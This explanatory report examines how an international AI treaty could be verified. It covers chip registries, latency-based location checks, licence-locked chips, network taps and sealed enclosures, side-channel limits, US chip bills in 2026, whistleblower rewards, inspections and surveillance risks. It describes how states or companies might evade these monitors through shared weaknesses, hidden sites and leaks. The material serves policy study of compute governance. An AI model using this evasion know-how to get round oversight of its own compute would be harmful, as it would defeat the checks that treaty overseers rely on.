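A complete version of any one layer could verify compliance by itself. The reason to build several is that a cheater then has to get past all of them. Suppose that the six layers work independently and each would detect a given violation with a probability of 0.6. The chance that at least one detects it is

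1 − 0.4^6 ≈ 0.996.

If 20 actors each tried to train a prohibited model, an authority with these layers would have about a 92% chance of catching all of them.

The 0.6 is invented, and the result depends heavily on the layers being independent. Suppose each cheater has a 5% chance of finding a weakness that all six layers share, such as a corrupt official who sees every result before anyone else does. The detection probability falls to 0.95 × 0.996 ≈ 0.946, and the chance of catching all 20 actors falls to 33%. Violations escape 13 times as often as before, and adding more layers cannot raise the detection probability above 0.95. States are the most likely to find or create such a weakness. A government that tightly controls its scientists weakens both whistleblowing and interviews at once, and one that makes its own chips could tamper with several technical layers at the factory.

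The layers also have to cover every route to a violation. Baker et al. divide the inspectors' work into four tasks: confirming that declared models and outputs were produced as claimed, confirming that they have the required properties, accounting for all the computing at known data centres, and ruling out hidden ones. A well-informed cheater will exploit whichever task the inspectors do worst. For example, if inspectors have a 0.996 probability of detecting a violation at a declared site but only a 0.6 probability of detecting a hidden site, the cheater will build a hidden site.

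Extra layers also produce more false alarms. If each of the six layers independently flags 2% of honest sites, 11% of honest sites get at least one flag. An authority could wait for two flags before accusing a site. In the example, this cuts the share of honest sites accused to 0.6%, while the detection probability falls only from 0.996 to 0.959.

The layers that rely on people could start soon because they need no new technology. Baker and his co-authors expect that cheaters will probably get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress on many open problems. Their framework also covers only projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months, so it suits rules for companies and states better than a treaty that also has to stop an expert with a few dozen chips.

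### Knowing where the chips are

A chip registry is an official record of who holds each regulated chip and where. The factory would enter each chip before it leaves, owners would report every sale, move or disposal, and inspectors would visit a random sample of chips to compare them with the record. If a fraction f of the chips is missing and inspectors look for n of them, the chance that they notice is about

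1 − (1 − f)^n.

If 1% of the chips in a registry are missing, checking 300 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip, whether the registry lists 100,000 chips or ten million. Random audits are much worse at finding small losses. If 16 chips were missing from a registry of a million, inspectors would have to check about 170,000 to have the same chance.

A registry needs no new technology, but it works only if the first entries are right and inspectors can tell a real chip from a fake. In the Super Micro case, replica servers allegedly fooled auditors who looked at them. A working chip can prove its identity with a secret key stored inside it, which a non-working replica can't do. A registry with this check would expose a company that secretly resells its chips, but not a government that under-reports its own factories' output.

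Location verification would let the authority check many registered chips without sending anyone. The newsletter Transformer describes the usual method in *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends a signal to the chip, the chip answers with proof of its identity, and the server measures how long the answer took. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the answer arrives after t milliseconds, the chip is therefore at most

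150 × t kilometres

away. An answer within 5 milliseconds to a server in Kuala Lumpur puts the chip within 750 kilometres, which rules out mainland China, roughly 2,000 kilometres away. An owner can delay an answer but can't speed up light, so even the most skilled one can't make a chip look closer than its signal allows. A slow answer proves little, because the chip may be far away or the network may be busy.

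Engineers have demonstrated location verification on H100s. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimates that a software version would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years, and recommends combining it with a central registry. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* objects that location technologies can be brittle and that nobody has tested them at scale. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* concedes that software is easier to fool than purpose-built hardware, but argues that software checks would still deter large smuggling projects, which would have to fake the location of thousands of chips.

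The method assumes that nobody can copy a chip's secret key and that the chip is connected to a network. If a chip doesn't respond, the authority learns only that it should question the owner. Such questions would still have been a serious problem for the smugglers in the American prosecutions, who relied on false papers and front companies, but a much smaller one for a state that kept its chips at home. Under a treaty, the United States and China would each be entitled to hold chips on their own territory, and the test couldn't distinguish a declared data centre from an undeclared one in the same city, because one millisecond of uncertainty corresponds to 150 kilometres.

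Chips could also monitor each other. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes a scheme in which systems that belong together repeatedly check that the others are still there. This doesn't reveal where they are, but anyone who wanted to move one undetected would have to move the whole group.

### Chips that need permission to run

A location check can reveal that a chip has gone missing, but it does not stop the chip from working. Under offline licensing, a chip stops working when its licence runs out, even if it has no connection to the licensing authority. Ansari describes a design by the researcher James Petrie in which the authority issues a digitally signed licence for a certain amount of computing. Small security circuits in the chip check the signature and reduce the allowance as the chip works. When the allowance runs out,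 they block the chip until it receives a new licence. The circuits also generate random numbers, which let them reject an old licence if the owner tries to reuse it.

Each circuit needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, and 10,000 copies would take up less than 1% of an H100. Each circuit is physically exposed, but an attacker would have to defeat circuits all over the chip to unlock it.

The length of a licence limits how much computing a thief can do with stolen chips. If 1,000 H100s with monthly licences were stolen just after renewal, they could pass the proposed treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP well before the licences expired. To keep them under the limit, licences would have to last less than 12 days, and honest owners would lose computing time whenever a renewal was late.

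Licensing would make smuggled chips almost worthless to companies and individuals who couldn't break the circuits. Between rival states, the difficulty is deciding who signs the licences. A government that licenses its own chips can license a violation, but if both governments have to sign, either can shut down the other's data centres by refusing. Baker and his co-authors suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. This protects against abuse, but a suspected cheater with a veto could block action against itself.

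Petrie and colleagues (2025) proposed a more ambitious design called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. As Ansari describes it, a second "guarantee processor" shares a tamper-proof enclosure with the AI chip and monitors every instruction and all data going in and out. The guarantee processor can count operations without counting any twice, and engineers could program it to enforce other rules, which makes the guarantee flexible. One strong enclosure is easier to protect than thousands of small circuits, but a state laboratory that broke the enclosure would defeat the whole system. Nobody has published an estimate of how much the extra processor would slow the AI chip.

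A cheaper option is to use the performance counters that H100s already contain. Engineers designed them to find faults, and owners can access them through the chip's built-in software, so Ansari considers them the weakest choice against a hostile operator. They might be good enough for domestic rules where cloud companies cooperate.

No working prototype of governance-grade metering exists. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop it, and that it would take another four years to spread widely, for a total of five and a half to eight years. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a project that needs 100,000 of today's chips would need only about 240 of them after five and a half years. Chips sold before the new ones arrive would have no lock, and would become more useful to a violator for as long as they lasted. Enforcers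 would therefore still need to find and register old chips, or replace them.

Owners may also have years to work on a chip in private, and it is doubtful whether any enclosure can withstand a major state for that long. Ansari therefore recommends holding chips to the standard used for seals at nuclear sites, which must show when someone has broken them but don't have to be unbreakable. This works only if inspectors can return to check the seal, so it helps at declared sites but not with chips that have gone missing.

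### Monitoring a rival's data centre

Two rival governments could hardly rely on locked chips alone, because neither would trust hardware that the other had made or altered. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft published online to attract criticism, starts from this worst case. It assumes that the operator of a data centre is a state with the world's best hackers, working together with all its companies, and that the inspector is another such state that wants to steal the operator's secrets. The proposed system leaves the existing AI chips alone and monitors the cables:

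1. A simple device on each cable copies the traffic and converts it into hashes, short codes that would come out differently if anybody changed the data.
2. The inspector receives only the hashes, and the operator keeps the data.
3. Later, the inspector chooses some hashes at random and asks the operator to produce the data behind them.
4. The operator feeds this data into a sealed group of computers on the site, which check it against the hashes, re-run the declared work and compare the results.
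5. Only an answer in an agreed form, such as "complies", leaves the site.

The hashes commit the operator to its records before it knows which ones the inspector will choose. If inspectors check one record in 1,000, they have a 95% chance of catching an operator that falsified 3,000 records, but less than a 10% chance if it falsified only 100. The system is therefore much better at catching a long training run, which produces many records, than at catching a few forbidden uses of a permitted model.

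This approach largely avoids the problem of operators studying the classifier to evade it, because they still can't predict the sample. But re-running a program shows only that the operator ran it, and somebody still has to decide whether the program is lawful. Baker et al. list tests for deliberately misleading code and data among the unsolved research problems.

Cable taps also miss work that never crosses a monitored cable. Inspectors would therefore add their own power meters to estimate whether the chips could have done undeclared work, though experiments by Kimpson and colleagues show that meter readings can leave considerable doubt. Rahman is building a small test system with other sensors, according to a project page on the funding platform Manifund. It will combine six consumer graphics cards with a thermal camera, microphones and magnetic sensors, because an operator could falsify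 the chips' own readings. The listed sensor equipment costs about $1,900, including a 3D printer.

The draft relies on layers of monitoring rather than tamper-proof hardware. It assumes that cameras, sensors and possibly guards of different backgrounds will watch the equipment, and that each side will build its own devices and compare their results. A state could still practise an attack in secret on a copy of the monitoring system. According to the draft, even a well-rehearsed attack would have to get past every layer on every attempt.

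False alarms are a particular danger between rivals. A hash can fail to match because of a software fault or a cosmic ray that changes a single bit. If an operator can always blame a malfunction, the threat of detection deters much less, but an inspector who treats every fault as cheating will soon destroy the agreement. The draft proposes testing the system beforehand to learn what ordinary errors look like. Both sides would also agree on a series of further disclosures that ends in a finding of error or bad faith. The draft leaves some questions to its readers, including what those disclosures should be.

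### How much data may leak

Network taps are useful only if almost all the data passes through them, and an operator might try to send some of it by another route. Blocking every possible leak would be extremely expensive. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which also published the draft treaty, has looked at whether inspectors could tolerate small ones. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) argues that they could, because a hidden AI project has to move a lot of data. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 560 billion bits. At 5 kilobits per second, moving it would take

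560 × 10^9 ÷ 5,000 ≈ 1.1 × 10^8 seconds,

or about three and a half years. Groups of chips that normally exchange updates after every training step couldn't work together at that speed either.

To limit a leak to a few kilobits per second, inspectors can use a law of information theory. The highest rate at which a channel can carry information is

C = B × log2(1 + S ÷ N),

where B is the width of the frequency band, S the strength of the signal and N the strength of the noise. Metal enclosures make S smaller. Jammers make N larger, and inspectors can subtract the noise from their own sensors' readings because they know exactly what the jammers are sending. To hold a band one gigahertz wide to one kilobit per second, the signal must be about 1.4 million times weaker than the noise. According to the MIRI study, some existing enclosures weaken radio signals by a factor of ten billion over a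 wide range of frequencies.

Inspectors would also search at random for hidden equipment and sometimes take a device apart. A cheater would have to evade all of these checks, whereas in ordinary computer security the defender fails after one successful break-in. The study estimates that the parts would cost less than 1% as much as the computers they protect, or about $3 million for 10,000 H100s costing $310 million, not counting guards and inspectors. This estimate is based on three weeks of research, not a working installation. The study leaves open whether taking devices apart would favour the inspector or the cheater.

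The figure of three and a half years also depends on how much data has to move. A model a tenth of the size would take about four months. The limit also has to apply to a whole site, because 100 enclosures that each leaked 5 kilobits per second could together move the larger model in 13 days. The limit protects ideas far less than it protects models, because a one-megabyte file describing a new training method would take less than half an hour to move. An operator worried about trade secrets would therefore want much stricter limits on the inspector's own equipment.

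### Laws and products in 2026

No government programme supports these systems for monitoring a rival, whereas location checks have progressed quickly. The Chip Security Act, which members of the US Congress introduced in May 2025, would make the Commerce Department require a way to track the location or monitor the inventory of exported advanced chips. Chipmakers would also have to notify the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reported that on 3 December 2026 the last senator whose consent was needed agreed to attach the Act to the annual defence bill. The defence bill had not yet passed, though Congress has passed one every year for half a century.

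How much the act achieves will depend on which checks the department chooses. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) listed signals from landmark servers as one option, alongside on-site audits and certificates from American companies that operate the chips. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) also treated audits, legal attestations and location trackers as alternatives. A signed statement would have done little good in the Super Micro case, where the accused include a co-founder of the company. The budget office expected the bill to require only ten more officials, at a cost of $12 million up to 2031. Ten people could run an automated system that reports missing chips, but they couldn't inspect many warehouses.

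In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the tracking requirements as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, later said that Nvidia staff had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests to confirm his account. Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle. In September, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group, found that signal-based checks were also the cheapest option, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026).

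Nvidia had already built much of what the bill asks for. Its Fleet Intelligence software, announced in December 2025, estimates a chip's location from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers. At first, customers could choose whether to install it (TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*). On 30 November 2026, days before its chief executive testified to Congress, the company said it would require some foreign cloud providers that specialise in AI to use the software, and that it would check customers' sites after delivery. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reported that the software covered more than 100,000 chips, which is probably about 0.5% or less of the Nvidia chips in service in approved countries. The timing suggests that the change owed more to political pressure than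 to Nvidia's commercial interests. Nvidia adopted the requirement voluntarily and could drop it once that pressure fades.

Foreign buyers also object. China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia about whether location features could give the United States a way into secure systems, which Nvidia denies. *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, an article by the industry group ITI in Dataquest, warned that the bill's mention of "workload verification methods" would deepen customers' worries about privacy. This criticism applies much more to classifiers and taps than to location checks, which measure delay and don't reveal what a chip is computing. Still, customers who distrust American chips have a reason to buy Chinese ones, which the law would not cover.

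*The Chip Security Act*, from CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, replies that the bill can't be read as requiring a kill switch or any other mechanism that hinders a chip's operation. That reassures customers, but it also means the government could learn that a chip was in the wrong country without being able to turn it off. Foster had wanted stronger controls from the start. In 2025 he planned a bill to stop unlicensed chips from starting up, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*. He now intends to propose a bill in 2027 requiring every advanced chip to verify its licence before it goes online.

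## Enforcement through informants, inspections and intelligence

A hidden AI project can avoid locked chips by using older ones and keep inspectors away from its cables by never declaring the site. But it still needs staff, money and suppliers, which police, tax authorities and intelligence agencies have long experience investigating. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to be the most effective ways to detect covert projects. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements. Six include challenge inspections, five would protect whistleblowers, only two would use financial intelligence, and only two would monitor where researchers work.

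### How a reward changes an insider's choice

An insider who thinks about reporting a violation has something to gain and something to lose. Suppose a report leads to a successful case with probability q and then earns a reward R. The employer identifies the informant with probability s, which costs her L in lost pay and other harm. In purely financial terms, reporting is worthwhile when

q × R > s × L.

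Conscience and loyalty also influence whether people report, so some will do so without a reward and others will refuse any amount. A reward can persuade only the people between these two groups.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, pays informants 10–30% of the money it collects in cases with sanctions above $1 million, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). If an AI company paid a $300 million fine under a similar scheme, the informant would receive $30–90 million. If the case had a one-in-ten chance of success, her expected reward would be $3–9 million. If she also had a 50% chance of being exposed, and exposure would cost her $10 million in future earnings, her expected loss would be $5 million, so informing would be worth the risk at the 30% rate but not at the 10% rate. If confidentiality cut the chance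 of exposure to 10%, her expected loss would fall to $1 million, and informing would be worth the risk even at the 10% rate.

A reward set as a share of the fine would not attract well-paid informants if the fine is small. The American state laws set fines too low to deter a large company, with a maximum of $1 million for a first violation. A 30% reward would then be at most $300,000, or $30,000 on average at the same 10% odds.

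Rewards also raise the amount an employer would have to pay to keep insiders silent. At the highest reward and without confidentiality, the insider gains about $4 million on average by reporting. Matching that for all 200 insiders would cost an employer $800 million, far more than the $100 million that the violation is worth in the earlier examples. Matching it for 10 insiders would cost $40 million and leave a profit. These figures are rough because insiders who report together have to share the reward.

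### What rewards have produced in finance and tax

Tax informants have helped the US government recover more than $8 billion since 2007 and have received over $1.4 billion, according to the IRS (2026). Their awards come to about 17 cents for each dollar recovered. The SEC's programme has awarded about $2 billion, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Whistleblower Program Sees Dramatic Drop in 2025 Award Payouts*.

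Most informants receive no award. In the 2024 financial year, the IRS opened 14,926 award claims and made 105 awards, totalling $123.5 million. Most of these awards were for older claims, so the figures don't give a success rate, but it is clearly low. The SEC received about 27,000 tips in 2025, about 12,000 of them from two people. It made awards to 48 people that year and denied them to 275. An AI authority would therefore need enough staff to sort through the tips and enough technical expertise to recognise the good ones.

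The totals don't show how much the agencies would have recovered without rewards, since some informants would have come forward anyway. Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Annual Report Confirms Decline in Whistleblower Award Payments* cites a 2024 study by the Royal United Services Institute, a British research group, which found that rewards increase the number of reports. The outlet, which campaigns for whistleblowers, warns that fewer people will come forward now that SEC awards have fallen from $600 million in 2023 to about $60 million in 2025. The IRS says that tips give it information it "would not otherwise know about". Its claim is plausible because its random audits missed nearly all the offshore accounts that taxpayers later disclosed.

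Tips help enforcement only if the authority acts on them. In December 2026, unnamed sources told CBS News that the US Commerce Department had cut back dozens of investigations into the diversion of Nvidia chips after meetings with the company's executives, according to Common Dreams' *Khanna Calls to Impeach Trump Commerce Secretary* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said he had nothing to hide and was due to testify later that month. If the allegation is true, a reward programme run by the same department could have attracted many more tips without leading to more cases.

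### Whistleblower bills in Congress

A federal bill to protect AI whistleblowers was still pending in November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 and tried to speed it through the Senate in late September 2026. The bill would forbid retaliation against current and former employees and contractors of AI companies who report security flaws, breaches of federal AI law or a company's failure to respond to a specific danger. In the formula above, this would reduce the informant's expected loss.

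The US Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* would add rewards for informants, but only for reports of illegal exports. The Senate passed it unanimously in 2026 and sent it to the House (Office of Senator Mike Rounds, *Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*). A House committee had approved its own version that April (Congress Docket, *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, 2025). Informants would receive 10–30% of the fines collected, and a credible report would have to lead to a formal investigation within 60 days (*Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*). That is fast compared with the smuggling prosecutions, but a three-month training run would be two-thirds complete by then.

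Some informants can already claim a reward through lawsuits over fraud against the government or through a Justice Department pilot programme that covers export violations, according to National Law Review's *Reporting Technology Import/Export Violations*.

### How many people know

Suppose that 200 people know about a violation and each has a 1% chance per year of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance of at least one report within a year is

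1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 0.87.

With 10 insiders, the chance of a report is only about 10%. If the 200 insiders have to keep the secret for just three months, the chance falls to about 39%.

Leading AI models have had hundreds of contributors. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* counted 287 people credited for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. These lists leave out many people who could notice a secret data centre, such as builders, maintenance workers and suppliers. However, not everyone who works on a project knows enough to recognise a violation.

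The leaders of a secret project have strong reasons to prevent such independent decisions. They can select loyal people, watch them closely and tell each person as little as possible. Suppose half of all projects prevent all reports this way, while each insider in the other half has a 2% chance of reporting. The average chance per insider is still 1%, but the chance of a report from a 200-person project drops to 49%, and hiring more people barely raises it. At the rate implied by the first defection from Biopreparat, the chance of a report from a project that size would be little more than 1%.

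A government can also stop an informant from reaching anybody. It may have put cameras in her home and spyware on her computer, so ordinary encryption would not protect her. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests a procedure that states could write into an agreement:

1. Employees with relevant knowledge regularly visit an office that the inspectors have secured.
2. All visits last equally long, so the employer can't tell who reported something.
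3. Each employee checks the employer's declarations about her own work on a computer whose screen only she can see.
4. She may report a discrepancy within limits both sides have agreed, but may not hand over models, data or code.

A violator might leave the most knowledgeable people off the list or send impostors. Inspectors could search publications and social media for names missing from the list, and an impostor could also become an informant. But the procedure needs the host government's cooperation. Rahman notes that a whistleblower programme that one country runs alone can't easily reach people inside another country's secret project. Scher suggests guaranteeing asylum to informants from such projects and their families.

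Automation could weaken all these schemes. If AI systems took over most of the research, a project that now needs 200 people might need 10. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* predicts that managers and data-centre workers would still be needed, and suggests requiring developers to train AI systems that do engineering to refuse unlawful work and report it. A violator would then need someone to remove this training, and that person could also inform. The requirement would not help if the violator already had a capable model without this training.

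### Challenge inspections and intelligence

Inspectors may learn from an informant where to look, but they still have to get in before the evidence disappears. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in any member state, and the host may not refuse. According to Scher, no country has used this right. Its disuse alone doesn't show whether it deterred violations or whether governments were unwilling to risk a public accusation that proved wrong.

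For AI research, Scher proposes international search warrants for buildings, files and computers. An international judge accepted by the host country might approve each one. The judge's approval would limit abuse by foreign inspectors, but any official who learned of a warrant in advance could warn the target. He therefore also suggests giving only short notice, as in chemical weapons inspections.

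Short-notice inspections are better at finding hardware than at proving how it was used. A site with 10,000 H100s would have about 1,250 servers of eight chips each, which nobody could remove unnoticed in a few hours, but the operator could delete incriminating code in minutes. Inspections can therefore enforce a ban on undeclared hardware much more easily than a rule about what researchers may study.

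Inspectors also need to know which building to enter. If one of 10,000 candidate buildings contains a hidden data centre, inspectors without tips would search about 5,000 on average before finding it. If one in ten tips is correct, they would need about ten visits per discovery. Nine of those ten visits would still be to innocent hosts, and the resentment this caused could threaten the treaty.

Much of the information about where to look would probably come from national intelligence agencies, as it did in the nuclear cases. Since the 1970s, arms control treaties have explicitly allowed countries to monitor one another by such means and forbidden them to interfere with that monitoring. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* would leave spying to these agencies, because giving an international body that power would expose every member to new risks. Smaller countries could rely on the United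 States and China to watch each other, but they would find it hard to check either one's accusations.

### Following the money and the specialists

Financial investigators could look for payments that suggest rented chips or unusual hiring, and check whether an organisation's income and spending are consistent and its explanations make sense. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* gives the example of an AI company that claims to have spent $1 billion worth of computing on weather simulations, which would justify an inspection. Forged accounts might pass an audit, but anyone who knows the real figures could report the forgery.

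How well this method works depends on the size of the purchase. A private company could hardly hide spending $310 million on 10,000 H100 chips, but eight would cost about $250,000, an amount many ordinary businesses spend on equipment without attracting attention.

Authorities can also make suppliers check their customers. Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation* describes a US rule from early 2025 that tells chip factories to treat advanced chips as restricted AI processors unless an exemption applies. Officials introduced it after discovering that chips TSMC had made for a company called Sophgo were really Huawei's AI processors. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, wrote that Huawei had obtained millions of them through this front company. In May 2025, the government announced it would not enforce the rule. According to Moolenaar, factories have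 generally complied anyway, but their cooperation may not last if nobody checks.

Specialists are another scarce input. Since only thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance frontier AI, an authority could keep track of where they work and ask questions if many of them left their jobs at once. Even fewer people could defeat hardware security features. Academics interviewed for *Verifying International Agreements on AI* estimated that the United States had 100 to 200 hardware security researchers and Europe had at least 200. Inspectors might be able to give most of them a chance to report that a violator had approached them.

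Highly skilled actors are in one respect easier to monitor than ordinary offenders, because there are so few of them. However, a list of them would go out of date as students learned the field and AI models supplied more of the expertise. People also change jobs or stop publishing for many innocent reasons, so investigators could reasonably ask why someone had done so, but they would need more evidence before accusing that person of breaking the rules.

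Scher also suggests sting operations, in which investigators pose as recruiters for a secret project or as buyers of chips. Stings catch only people who respond, but they could deter others, because a researcher who receives a secret offer would have to wonder whether it came from the police.

### Verifying limits on research

The draft treaty's limits on research into better algorithms are especially hard to enforce against highly skilled actors, because such research needs little hardware. Scher cites a study of the innovations behind two major models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed about half of the innovations with less than eight H100-equivalents, or about 10^21 FLOP in total. Eight H100s could do that in about a day and a half at peak speed, and the treaty would let anyone own 16. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all such small clusters.

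He lists 28 mechanisms that might help to verify research limits. They fall into four groups by target, and he ranks the mechanisms within each group by an informal judgement of costs and benefits:

| Target | Mechanisms | Highest priority | Lowest priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers | Sting operations |
| Declared organisations likely to break the rules | 12 | Automated review of their code | Secure workplaces without personal devices |
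| Use of declared chips | 5 | Reviewing training runs for new methods | Letting chips run only approved models |
| Spread of dangerous knowledge and AI models | 3 | Preventing the development of AI that can do AI research | Securing existing algorithms and data |

Nobody has tested the list as a whole, and Scher doesn't count five of its 28 items as verification in the usual sense. These five include all of the last group, which is meant to make violations harder.

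At declared organisations, an AI system would read code, experiment records and documents, and tell inspectors only whether it had found forbidden research. Inspectors would have to be sure that the system saw everything and that nobody had manipulated it. Auditors could also work full-time at these organisations, as government inspectors have done at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Developers could register their research plans in advance. Registration would mainly prevent accidental violations, but would also make it harder for a violator to claim ignorance later.

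Scher considers secret data centres the most difficult challenge, and thinks AI research is harder to detect than past weapons programmes were. Once AI can do the research itself, a violator may need only computing power, and no human experts who might report the project.

Inspecting the code of large training runs could limit what a covert project achieves even if nobody finds it. Inspectors would compare each run's code with methods known when the treaty began, and investigate anything new. Ideas that work in small experiments often fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need a big cluster to test and use them. If nearly all big clusters are under inspection, a project that discovered a new method on eight hidden chips would have to reveal the method to use it on those clusters. Inspections would not help against a state with a large secret data centre, and they would become less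 useful as researchers became able to do this work on smaller clusters.

Overall, Scher is uncertain how easily countries could verify research limits, even though he is the first author of the draft treaty that contains them.

### Personal penalties and amnesty

The draft treaty requires governments to prevent forbidden research but does not specify penalties, which Scher thinks could include prison. He expects the penalties, social stigma and loss of investment under a ban to cut work on frontier AI research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls this figure speculative. If algorithmic progress slowed in proportion, a threefold annual improvement would fall to between 1% and 12%. Progress might slow less than this, because those who carried on might be unusually determined and AI could replace some of those who stopped.

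Personal liability requires proof of who knew what. To make that proof easier to get, Scher suggests that five or more employees from different divisions regularly sign a statement that their organisation is doing no forbidden research. American law already requires chief executives to certify their companies' financial reports and makes false certification a crime. Scher expects the employees' statements to be cheap but ineffective against a highly competent violator.

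Losing access to chips could hurt an AI company more than a fine, since it couldn't train or run its models without them. A supplier or licensing authority could impose this penalty even on a foreign company that no court could reach. The penalty would do little against a project that already had its hardware, or a state with its own chip factories. It would also harm customers and employees who had done nothing wrong.

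Severe penalties for individuals can discourage the people whose reports an authority needs, because everyone in a hidden project may be guilty of something. Suppose prison would cost a researcher $5 million in lost pay, and her project has a 20% chance of being discovered. She would lose $1 million on average by staying silent and the full $5 million by confessing. Doubling the sentence would widen that gap from $4 million to $8 million. An amnesty for people who report early removes this obstacle, and she may then come forward even for a modest reward.

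Amnesty isn't among Scher's 28 mechanisms, but other authorities have used leniency. In its campaign against offshore tax evasion, the United States didn't prosecute those who confessed. The SEC pays informants who took part in the misconduct, but less than it pays others. In 2025, it reduced four awards for this reason and eight because the informant had waited too long. An AI authority could offer full amnesty only to the first person to report a project, and only before an investigation began. Each insider would then have to worry that a colleague might report first. The authority would probably have to exclude the organisers, who could otherwise start a project knowing they had a safe way out.

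### Surveillance, false accusations and abuse

Many of these measures would intrude on people who have broken no rules. Software would record what researchers do on their work devices, officials would read papers before publication, and intelligence agencies might intercept private messages. Scher warns that governments could misuse such powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Even a well-meaning authority might damage research the treaty allows. Whistleblower programmes carry much less of this risk because they don't require monitoring everyone.

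Screening people with lie detectors can easily harm the innocent. Suppose 20,000 researchers take a test that is right 90% of the time, and 50 of them work on a hidden project. The test would flag 45 of the 50, along with 1,995 honest researchers. American intelligence agencies use polygraphs on their staff, but scientists have not established that polygraphs are reliable for screening. Scher would still fund research into better methods and use weak results only as a reason to investigate further. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* advises against developing better lie detectors because governments could abuse them.

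Rewards can also produce false accusations, since an employee may invent a violation for money or revenge. The proposed remedy is to pay only when independent evidence confirms the report, but an investigation can still ruin an innocent person's reputation long before clearing them. Both sides could agree in advance on a narrow set of interview questions, and an official from the researcher's own country could supervise the interview. That official might protect the researcher from foreign inspectors, but could also intimidate a researcher who wanted to talk. Automated systems could review code and documents first and refer them to a person only if they found something suspicious.

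The framework in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* would leave most researchers alone because it covers only very large projects. Limits on research can't exempt small projects in the same way, because useful ideas can come from work on eight chips or fewer. Scher also leaves open which research a treaty should forbid. Until that is clearly defined, researchers can't know whether they are breaking the rule, and a government could stretch a vague definition to cover people it wanted to silence.
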